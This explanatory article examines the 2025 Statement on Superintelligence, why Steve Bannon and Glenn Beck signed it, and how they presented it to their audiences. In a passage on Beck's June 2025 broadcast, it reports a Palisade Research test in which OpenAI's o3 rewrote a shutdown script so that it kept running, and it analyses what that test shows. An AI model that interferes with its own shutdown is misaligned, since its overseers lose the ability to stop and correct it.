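# Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

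## What did the statement ask for, and who signed it?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence appeal that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public wants it. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right, were among the first to sign. Other early signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

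FLI has worked since 2014 on what it regards as extreme risks from technology, chiefly AI but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and technology investor, were early supporters, Dastin (2025) reported for Reuters in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. Its public face is Max Tegmark, an AI researcher and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was FLI's president when the statement came out and is now its chair. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, was executive director and is now chief executive, according to the Future of Life Institute. In Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, Tegmark said the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" until then, and he thought the list of signatories marked a change in who was taking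 part.

### The sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and be able to control it, and the second is "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition has no end date. It covers only superintelligence, so chatbots and software for finding new drugs fall outside it. It applies to development, which makes it stricter than a ban on release. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely". Under a rule like that, a company could build the system and keep it in-house. Under the actual text, scientists would have to agree before anyone had a superintelligence to test.

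Both conditions also have to hold at once. A machine that every specialist judged safe would stay illegal for as long as the public did not want it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, played this down, writing that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the scientific condition, but it omits the public one. The statement also calls for a "prohibition", which is a strong word for a safety requirement.

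FLI named no government, treaty or agency to enforce the prohibition, though Tegmark hoped the race for superintelligence would become stigmatized "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". FLI also didn't specify which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus, whether the public that must agree is America's or the world's, or how to measure either kind of agreement.

The threshold is the hardest gap to fill. The statement's preamble refers to AI that "significantly" beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead and omits "significantly". A system might meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, and FLI proposed no test for either. A developer may also be unable to tell beforehand which training run will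 produce superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, addressed this problem in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, where he interpreted the signers as opposing any step with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to estimate the chance.

Critics complained mainly about this vagueness. In an exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, Tegmark answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Political demands do usually seem to begin this way. The comparison is less helpful for drafting the law, because reformers could point to children working in factories, while nobody can yet point to a superintelligence.

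### The preamble

A short preamble above the sentence begins with the benefits of AI tools, which "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". Many of the signers favour what they call tool AI, meaning systems that do specific jobs under human direction, but object to many leading companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade.

FLI then lists the worries that this goal has raised. People might become economically obsolete because machines could do all work better, or disempowered, with no real say over what happens to them. They might also lose freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. The list ends with national security risks and possible human extinction. Someone could sign because of just one of these worries.

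The word "control" is ambiguous here. AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems they have built. But in the preamble the word comes directly after civil liberties and dignity, so a reader could just as easily take it to mean control that citizens lose to a company or a government.

The preamble's stated purpose is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A thousand people can each worry about superintelligence in private and assume that their own side would laugh at them for it. If they all see the same list of signatories, and know that the others have seen it too, they can no longer assume that. For this purpose the names matter at least as much as the wording,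 and a signatory from an unexpected camp helps more than another computer scientist.

### The two letters of 2023

FLI had published an earlier open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk. None of the major companies paused, and Castanet recalled that Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

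Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, asked for much less. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no particular policy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticized the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), but he signed this one, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

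The 2025 statement is more prescriptive than the extinction sentence, because it demands a prohibition, but narrower than the pause letter, which would have stopped ordinary work at every leading laboratory. The prohibition concerns a kind of system that did not exist. It is harsher in one respect, because it would not expire automatically, as the six-month pause would have. Mowshowitz argues that the statement's loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. His argument depends on that forecast being right, and FLI's press release cites leading experts who think such systems are less than ten years away.

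FLI borrowed part of its preamble from the 2023 extinction statement, including the phrase about common knowledge of a "growing number of experts and public figures". The 2023 text describes these people as taking severe risks seriously, while the 2025 text describes them as opposing a rush to superintelligence, which is a position on what to do.

The kinds of people who signed also changed. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, but neither of the two AI executives it names, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, runs any of those companies. Instead of the industry's leaders, FLI got clergy, politicians and broadcasters. The Center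 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The centre is an ally, so its judgment is not neutral, but it was conceding the record to another organisation's letter.

### How many signed

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on launch day, and TechCentral.ie's *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025) reported more than 850 the next day. These early figures probably cover the signers FLI had recruited before the launch, because FLI claimed more than 15,000 in a post on 22 October. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 at the time of writing, and FLI's October newsletter put the total at about 65,000.

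A July 2026 copy of the statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Roughly nine-tenths of the signatures had therefore arrived by the October newsletter, and the list grew slowly afterwards. A June 2026 copy of a panel of open letters elsewhere on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) site gives a conflicting total of 134,015. The lower figure is safer because it comes with a breakdown and follows on from the earlier counts. FLI says that it checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review the signatures it publishes on its open letters. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post from launch day, plex (2025) wrote that the Ekō route seemed to involve less checking.

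Bloomberg, Reuters and AFP all reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025, but two of FLI's own dates can mislead readers. Its press release begins with "Today" but now carries the date 27 March 2026, and its panel of open letters dates the statement to 22 September 2025.

### The names

FLI counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories at launch and eight in its October newsletter. Other signatories included Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson also signed, as did Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, and seven former members of Congress from both parties.

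Three more signers could arguably be counted as part of the American right. The clearest case is Johnnie Moore. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes him as an evangelical leader who was one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed.) Walter Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, a religious office, so he belongs here more for the people he represents than for any partisan role. Mark Beall used to direct AI strategy and policy at the Department of Defense, and he testified about AI competition with China before a House committee four months before the launch (Beall, 2025). His name was already on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 list.

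FLI gave Bannon and Beck more prominence than any of these three. When Mowshowitz looked at the statement's front page, they were listed sixth and seventh, after three AI scientists and two businessmen and immediately before Rice. The press release called them "leading media voices". Castanet described their presence as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, at a time when his White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Neither the press release nor the October newsletter names another conservative broadcaster. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, also singled out Bannon and Beck in its report.

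Bannon ran the website Breitbart News, then took charge of Trump's 2016 campaign in its last months and served as White House chief strategist until August 2017. He now hosts *War Room*, a daily political programme on the channel Real America's Voice, where Joe Allen covers technology. Beck is a talk-radio host who had a nightly show on Fox News until 2011 and founded the conservative outlet TheBlaze.

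Press reports tend to group the two men as right-wing or conservative. Bannon calls himself a nationalist, and the word fits him well because he judges trade, immigration and big business by what they do to American workers. It fits Beck less well, since he is a conservative talk-show host of an older type whose usual theme is individual liberty against concentrated power.

Bannon is a leading voice of the populist right, the part of the American right that puts nation, workers and tradition ahead of corporate interests, including those of large technology firms. Its rival inside Trump's coalition is the tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials who support Trump and want companies to develop AI fast and under few rules. Dastin read the signatures as a sign of "potentially growing AI unease" among populists while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in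 the administration. He was right to say "potentially", because two broadcasters are weak evidence of what a whole movement thinks.

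## What had Bannon and Beck said about AI before they signed?

Both men had talked regularly about AI long before October 2025. Beck interviewed the futurist Ray Kurzweil about it in 2012, and by early 2021 Bannon was warning viewers about Silicon Valley's plans for the human body. But their fears were not always about superintelligence, which the statement would prohibit. Four worries recur in their broadcasts: that machines will escape human control, that the owners of AI will gain too much power, that people will lose their work, and that the technology violates human nature. Only the first is what researchers mean by loss of control, and Bannon had said much less about it than Beck.

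### Human nature

Bannon's oldest complaint is about transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome sickness, ageing and death. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory* describes *War Room* broadcasts from February 2021 in which he called it "a religion of the technocratic elite" and accused that elite of wanting eternal life. Media Matters is a liberal watchdog hostile to Bannon, but the article gives dates and includes the clips. The technologies at issue were gene editing, robotics and implants, and the possibility of developers losing control of AI does not come up.

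Joe Allen regularly covered AI on Bannon's *War Room* as its transhumanism editor. For his master's degree at Boston University, he studied religion through cognitive science and human evolution, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. He was already working for the programme in August 2023, when he discussed his book *Dark Aeon*, which has a foreword by Bannon, on a Federalist radio show (*Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism*, 2023). Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes Allen's definition of transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind" with the machine, which is broad enough to include AI as well as brain implants.

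Allen objects to what AI developers are trying to build. Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Allen counts AI development among the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake, because the developers want to copy the human mind and then make something greater, "a de facto God". He calls himself a heterodox Christian and thinks a committed atheist should be disturbed too. If Allen is right, even a superintelligence that did everything its makers asked would be an affront, so safety research could not resolve his objection.

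Bannon's own version has more to do with competition between families. In The Harvard Salient's *An interview with Steve Bannon*, from early 2025, he expected AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design to converge on a "singularity" that produces enhanced humans. He guessed that at least a third of the population would accept the enhancements, and that the children of parents who refused on religious grounds would then fall behind. People who write about AI mostly use "singularity" for the point when machines can improve themselves and progress becomes too fast to predict. Bannon uses it for a change in people, so his use of the word is weaker evidence that he worried about superintelligence than it first appears.

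### Lost work

In the same interview Bannon said that entry-level administrative and technical jobs would be "gone very shortly". A few months later, in May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Bannon told the same reporters, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated" and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

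He raised the warning on *War Room* that day, 28 May. According to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025), he predicted mass unemployment among the young unless the country got ahead of the problem, but conceded that the technology might have "tremendous upside". The activist Charlie Kirk made much the same prediction on his own show.

Amodei's figure was a forecast, with no experiment behind it. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no material rise in American unemployment from AI. Mass unemployment had not arrived fourteen months after Amodei warned of it, though his forecast has until 2030 to come true, and a steady national rate could hide trouble among the young workers Bannon was talking about.

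Beck had used a more dramatic number, telling listeners of The Glenn Beck Program about predictions of 300 million layoffs. He was discussing Q*, an OpenAI project that came to light during the company's leadership crisis of November 2023. He soon turned to superintelligence, which he thought was very near. Jobs seem to have interested him mainly as a sign of how capable the machines would become.

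### The owners

Three days before Trump's second inauguration, Bannon gave an interview to National Public Radio. The published version, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025), doesn't mention AI. Inskeep asked him about the technology billionaires who were about to sit behind Trump at the ceremony. Bannon called them oligarchs who did not believe in self-government and described their preferred system as "techno-feudalism". His quarrel with Elon Musk had come to a head over H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. In the interview he feared the owners' power most, and feared for American workers almost as much.

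By June Bannon had joined the two subjects. Salon quoted a *War Room* episode in which he spoke of "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", though the quoted passage names only Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He expected AI to transform human life more radically than anything before it, and he objected that the most irresponsible people were in charge, out for money, power and eternal life. "It must be stopped," he said. Allen told Salon that Bannon probably did not mean the horsemen literally. But Allen thought Bannon was being much more literal than Allen himself would be when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. So Bannon's objections in the June broadcast were to AI's owners and on religious grounds, and hardly concerned the technology's own behaviour.

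The interview closest to the signature, *Steve Bannon*, dates from 3 October 2025, nineteen days before the launch. Bannon told Becker that AI was "literally out of control" and that companies could go all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task, "with no controls at all". The missing controls were laws and guardrails on "three or four companies", and the passage follows a long argument for breaking up monopolies. Bannon was using "control" in the political sense that the statement's preamble also leaves open, although out of context his words sound like a warning about losing control of AI itself.

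The distinction matters because antitrust enforcement might well fix concentrated ownership but would not obviously help with a machine that nobody can shut down. Splitting a few large developers into many smaller ones could even make the race harder to stop. Bannon also told Becker that the share prices of companies such as Nvidia and Tesla were partly "AI fantasy", a bubble as bad as that of the 1990s. Someone confident that AGI was imminent would have less reason to call the valuations fantasy, although companies building a dangerous technology can still be overpriced.

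Beck also uses a feudal image. In an undated Blaze article that may be later than the statement, he recalls a conversation with Kurzweil in 2011. He had said that if he used Google to research a competitor to Google, the company's AI could watch every keystroke, work out what he was planning and finish it first, since Google already had the money and the distribution. "And so you become a serf," he concluded, because the lord of the manor takes the idea. The AI in this story does exactly what its owner wants, which is nearly the opposite of a machine escaping control.

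Beck has applied the same suspicion to governments. In *Glenn: Stargate's dark truth*, he discussed a claim by Oracle's Larry Ellison that AI would make citizens behave, and said he had been warning about centralized power and runaway technology for thirty years.

### Machines that escape control

Beck was at first somewhat sympathetic to the people who wanted superintelligence. *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2012) introduced his television audience to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, and a year later The Blaze's *What happens when machine overtakes man* (2013) described Beck as a strong believer in Kurzweil's work. He already expected the results to be jarring. By April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, his tone was darker. The Blaze's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate* (2023) reports him warning that it might be too late to turn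 AI off, and that a system could misread its orders with disastrous results.

Beck discussed AI most fully in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, a rush transcript that was online by 9 June 2025. He read out a news story about Palisade Research, a safety organisation that had tested whether AI models would shut down when instructed. The researchers gave the models a series of mathematics problems and inserted a shutdown instruction after the third. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the shutdown script and so kept running. Beck drew a religious moral from the story, saying that people had denied their creator and that their own creation might now deny and kill them.

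He described the set-up fairly and read out Palisade's caution that such behaviour would become far more worrying in systems that run without human oversight. But he did not say how often o3 did this, which greatly affects how much the test shows. The behaviour also does not establish a motive. A model trained to finish its work might remove the script simply because the script would keep it from the next problem, with no preference about its own survival. "Rebelling" is therefore too strong, also because getting around a script is far short of escaping the researchers. The test is still relevant evidence, since being able to stop a system is a large part of controlling it, and o3 interfered with the means of stopping it.

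In the same broadcast, Beck said that machines would begin to improve themselves within a year, after which people could not safely unplug them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that this was coming very soon, but Beck added the one-year deadline himself. The shutdown test is not evidence for or against that deadline.

Yet Beck also told listeners that AI "is a tool" and that they would be all right if it was in trustworthy hands and its programming was open to view. His position was close to that of signers who favour tool AI and oppose superintelligence, though he emphasised who controls the tool. He was also working on an AI project, with teams in two hemispheres handing work to each other around the clock. He reassured his audience that a machine could never love, repent or kneel at the foot of the cross. Allen sees the attempt to build a greater mind as blasphemy, whereas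 Beck seemed to be saying that such a mind would always lack these capacities, which he thought mattered most.

A month later Beck discussed Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI had unveiled on 9 July. The Blaze's write-up of his monologue, *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), later became part of the record of a House hearing. Beck described three stages, from AI that does specific tasks, through AGI, to superintelligence, and he thought the last step "could be overnight". He considered Grok 4 the biggest move yet towards AGI. He compared it to an alien life form and wondered how it would view people "when we are ants to its intellect". Beck feared superintelligence itself, which the statement would ban.

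Beck's figures contradict each other. He said that Grok 4 scored 100% "on any test for any field", but the same article gives its score as 16.2% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to show how near a system is to general intelligence. The article also presents 16.2% as grounds for alarm without giving any earlier model's score, so a reader can't tell whether it was a large improvement. Beck then repeated predictions by Musk, the product's owner, that Grok would discover new materials and new physical laws, and insisted that these were "not fantasies". None of this shows that Beck was wrong about where AI was heading, but he was taking a sales pitch at face value and drawing a frightening conclusion from it.

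There is little comparable from Bannon. The closest is his remark on 28 May that the technology needed review before it "spins out of control", but he made it in a discussion of jobs.

### The fight over state laws

Bannon's main political action on AI before October 2025 concerned preemption, a federal measure that stops states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on such laws. Supporters wanted one national set of rules and thought a patchwork of state laws would help China. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also backed it.

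The Senate weakened the ban before dropping it. According to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, senators first made it a condition for receiving certain federal funds. Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a five-year version that exempted some laws, such as those protecting children. By the morning of 30 June, the measure seemed to have enough votes to pass.

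Nguyen reconstructed the next 24 hours in The Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called Bannon at eight in the morning and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled, but he agreed. The two men and their guests spent hours attacking what they called an "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis claimed that 3,000 viewers contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she abandoned the deal, while Davis pressed Trump's staff to keep the president out of it. At about six in the evening, Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had changed sides, two hours before she confirmed it. Trump never intervened, and at about four in the morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

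Accounts differ on how much of this was Bannon's doing. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that he and Davis had caused the collapse. Jason Van Beek, FLI's head of government affairs, also told Nguyen that events had gone roughly as the two men described them on the show. FLI therefore already had good reason to value Bannon over three months before it published his signature. But Blackburn's office disputed that he had persuaded her, and much of the story comes from Bannon and Davis themselves. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* lists many other opponents, including the Heritage Foundation, child safety groups and Republican governors and attorneys general. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* also credits a legal analysis by the group LawAI, which found on the Sunday night that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn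 cared about.

Bannon's early announcement is good evidence that he had direct access to Blackburn that day. It's weaker evidence that his call made her withdraw, because she also had a legal reason to do so. The final tally is even weaker evidence of his influence, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he had lost.

The vote was not about superintelligence either. Transformer called it a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and guessed that a ban limited to state laws on extreme risks would have passed. The post *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* likewise said that the opposition had almost nothing to do with its author's main worries about AI. The full title of Blackburn's column, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), named children, creators and conservatives as the winners. Bannon told Nguyen that he was not against AI,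 only against "completely unregulated AI driven by four people". He named Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks, and later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

### Conviction or rivalry?

Salon suggested that AI might be just another part of Bannon's struggle with Musk for influence over Trump. Some evidence supports this. Most of Bannon's recorded attacks on AI companies come from 2025, after the tech right had joined Trump's coalition and begun to compete with him for influence. His July list of dangerous men included Sacks, a White House official who did not run an AI laboratory but belonged to the rival faction. He had just seen from the Senate vote that the issue could defeat that faction, and he expected AI to matter in the 2028 election. Publicly signing a statement against superintelligence would serve the same campaign with almost no effort or risk.

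But rivalry can't explain the broadcasts of February 2021, when the technology billionaires were not yet competing with Bannon inside Trump's movement. It also doesn't explain why he gave Allen a platform and wrote the foreword to *Dark Aeon* in or before 2023, since by his own account Musk came over to Trump's side in May and June of 2024. When the two men fell out, it was over visas. If Bannon had taken up AI only to attack Musk, the January 2025 interview would have been an obvious place to raise it.

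Bannon's long record supports the view that he is sincerely horrified by the idea of remaking human beings and has disliked the people who want to do it for just as long. It doesn't show a long-standing fear that AI will escape control. His concern with AGI appears mainly in 2025, and the timing is hard to interpret because AI was advancing quickly and its makers were issuing the warnings he repeated. Most likely, his conviction came first, and his contest with the tech right determined how often he raised the subject and whom he blamed.

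Beck's case is simpler than Bannon's, because signing a call to prohibit superintelligence followed fairly directly from what he was already saying on air. Neither Nguyen nor AP mentions him in the fight over state laws, and he had no comparable feud with Musk, whose predictions he was repeating with awe in July. A radio host has a commercial reason to frighten people, and the dated record supports only about thirteen of the thirty years of warnings Beck claims. But he had been discussing machines more intelligent than people since at least 2012, and by the summer of 2025 he was telling his audience that they might be a year away.

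## How did they explain the statement to their audiences?

On launch day, Max Tegmark was a guest on episode 4870 of Bannon's *War Room*, "Revolt of the Luddites", and on Beck's radio show. Both hosts recommended the statement, but Bannon emphasised greed and the oligarchs who own AI, while Beck warned of machines becoming masters instead of tools.

The title of Bannon's episode uses "Luddite", usually an insult, as a term of pride. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and people now use the name for anyone who dislikes technology. Tegmark told Beck's listeners that many worried people stay quiet because they fear the label. Bannon seems not to have shared that fear. The original Luddites also fit his politics fairly well, since many of them objected less to machines than to employers who used machines to drive down wages.

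Joe Allen also took part in the *War Room* episode. Its automatic transcript has gaps and swaps his name with Tegmark's, so quotations from it need to be checked against the recording. A misattributed quotation could confuse Allen's unconditional religious objection with the statement's conditional prohibition. Tegmark also referred to research on oversight, which examines whether people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

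Beck's interview is easier to follow in detail. His website has a rush transcript that garbles several passages, but Blaze Media (2025), the company behind the outlet Beck founded, published a clearer account that helps to reconstruct some of them.

### Names and gods

Glenn Beck's *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!* opens with Beck reading the statement aloud and checking with Tegmark that this was all of it. He then announced "the first five signatories" and named seven: Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Bannon, himself, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose presence he found "mind-boggling". He skipped the scientists at the top of FLI's list. Tegmark put them back, comparing Yoshua Bengio and a colleague to Einstein and Oppenheimer. (The transcript calls the colleague "Stephen Hanson", almost certainly a mishearing of Geoffrey Hinton.)

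Beck asked what all these people had in common. In the transcript, Tegmark answers that "they aren't human", which must be an error for something like "they're all human", because he then asked whether people want a future that is "all about the machines". It was a good answer for this audience. A listener who distrusts Rice and Prince Harry might see their signatures as a reason not to support the statement, but she is on their side if the contest is between people and machines.

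Beck then asked whether anyone could stop superintelligence when, he said, Sam Altman "believes he's creating God" and many others in Silicon Valley want to meet the God they have made. He gave no source for these claims, and the Altman post that Tegmark quoted in reply doesn't mention God. Religious language about AI is common. The Irish Times (2025) attributes the phrase "digital God" to Elon Musk and talk of "godlike" capacities to Hinton, who signed the statement. Musk and Hinton were describing how powerful the technology might become, but Beck presented the metaphor as Altman's literal belief.

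### What Altman wrote in *The Merge*

Tegmark replied with the most specific evidence in the interview, a quotation from Altman's blog post *The Merge*. He said he had spent the morning reading some of Altman's early writing, from before a media team told Altman to tone down his rhetoric. The copy on Altman's blog has no date, but it was published by 7 December 2017, when Hudson (2017) replied to it in *We're not in the merge*.

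In *The Merge*, Altman argued that the "merge", his name for what people used to call the singularity, had begun some years earlier. He wrote that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and no single person understands the algorithms responsible. AI systems shape their users, who in turn improve the systems. He thought the merge "probably cannot be stopped", and that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and links between brains and machines would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first.

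He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so people and machines should become one team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He said it could take many forms and mentioned two, electrodes in the brain and very close friendship with a chatbot.

Tegmark quoted a passage in which Altman wrote that people will be the first species "to design our own descendants". Altman guessed that people can choose either to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or to "figure out what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) The rush transcript has "we can already see" instead of "we can either be", and "save" instead of "fade". The first error makes Altman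 seem to say that human obsolescence has begun, when he was describing a choice between two futures.

Tegmark probably read the words correctly, and he went on to the second option. But he stopped after the first to ask Beck how it sounded as a future for our children. A listener could easily conclude that Altman was recommending the bootloader option, when he had raised it as the outcome to avoid.

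Tegmark's summary, that Altman thinks people should merge with machines, is fair. But he went too far when he told Beck that someone would force his two-year-old son, Leo, to merge. Altman did not propose forcing anyone, and under his broad definition, anyone ruled by a phone has already started to merge. Still, Altman never asked whether people wanted any of this, and he treated the main question as settled by the laws of physics. When Tegmark asked who had consulted the average listener, Beck answered "Nobody", and Altman's post mentions no such consultation.

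Neither man mentioned that Altman's post ends by urging the whole world to take the matter much more seriously and saying that it needs worldwide coordination, which would be slow to arrange. A ban on superintelligence would also need coordination, so Altman and Tegmark were closer than Beck's listeners could have guessed. They were still far apart, because Altman thought prevention was hopeless and presumably wanted coordination to manage the merge.

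The remark about the media team is harder to support. In 2025 Altman published another long essay on the same theme, *The Gentle Singularity*, and TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him writing in it that "the merge happens slowly", so he had not dropped the idea or even the word. His tone was gentler, though, and he assured readers that people are "hard-wired" to care about other people and don't care very much about machines. He has also been blunt elsewhere. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls a podcast on which he likened the building of superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. He retreated more plainly after the interview. In July 2026 The Nation (2026) quoted him as wanting tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", and contrasted this with the 2017 post. Tegmark was right that Altman's language had softened, but he offered no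 evidence that publicists were the cause.

*The Merge* is also odd evidence for loss of control. Tegmark used it to show that a few executives were making plans for everybody's children, which is a complaint about consent. Hudson had identified the weakness that bears on control in 2017, when he observed that Altman's plan "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". If they don't, the merge won't happen, and humans will face the conflict that Altman hoped to escape. Tegmark didn't make this point on air, though it would have helped his argument.

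### Can anyone stop it?

Beck kept returning to the question of whether superintelligence can be stopped. Tegmark first answered that listeners should be suspicious of anyone who says no. He said lobbyists for the AI companies insist that superintelligence is unstoppable, just as an invading army tries to persuade a country that fighting is pointless. Blaze Media quotes him as calling this the "number one psy-op trick in the book", while the rush transcript has only "number one thing". A psy-op is a military operation to influence what people believe, and the word would be familiar to both Beck's listeners and *War Room* viewers.

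The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that profits from a race has a motive to call it inevitable. But the claim could still be true, and Altman was already making it in 2017, in a post where he wasn't lobbying for anything in particular. Tegmark used human cloning as an example of a profitable technology that people had turned down. He said he could make a lot of money by cloning Beck and other talented people, altering their DNA and selling their services. In the 1970s society discussed whether to allow such things, decided that it might lose control of the species, and attached so much stigma to cloning that it never happened.

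Beck objected that somebody in China had done it. Tegmark agreed and said that the Chinese government had sent the man to prison. They were probably thinking of He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from human embryos whose genes he had edited. Although this was gene editing rather than cloning, the case still supports Tegmark's claim that governments will enforce a taboo of this kind. He went on to argue from it that the Chinese government would not want an uncontrollable machine either.

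It also exposes a weakness in the comparison. China punished He after the babies were born, and the world could absorb the violation because it affected only a handful of people. Tegmark believes that a single superintelligence might wipe out humanity. A taboo that one determined researcher can break, and be punished for later, is too weak to prevent that. One practical difference does help Tegmark's case, because superintelligence would presumably take enormous data centres, which are much easier to notice than a fertility clinic. Beck came close to this point when he asked whether anyone could catch people who had laboratories and computing time. Tegmark assured him that it was "very possible" and turned to the regulation of medicines.

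### Medicines and sandwiches

Tegmark said that biotechnology firms could once sell any medicine they liked in supermarkets, until a tragedy made the public angry enough to demand safety standards. In the rush transcript, he says "a town called Solidify (phonetic)" caused "over 100,000 American babies" to be born without arms or legs. Blaze Media identifies the cause as thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness in the 1950s and 1960s. Its article keeps the figure of 100,000 but omits the word "American".

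This is wrong about the United States. Thalidomide never went on sale there in those years because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without better safety evidence. The usual worldwide estimate is around 10,000 affected babies. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, whose mothers had taken either pills from abroad or trial samples that the company gave to doctors. Both versions give the figure 100,000, so Tegmark probably did say it, though "American" might be the transcriber's mistake.

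The order of events is also wrong. Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide because Congress had required American companies since 1938 to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. It passed that law after an untested medicine killed more than a hundred people. Thalidomide led Congress to tighten the system in 1962, mainly by requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked.

The accurate history supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does. The United States escaped most of a catastrophe that struck elsewhere because it had already learned from a smaller one, whereas Tegmark described it as learning from the larger one. Anyone who fears a machine that nobody can switch off should prefer the accurate version, because there might be no chance to legislate after such a machine causes a catastrophe.

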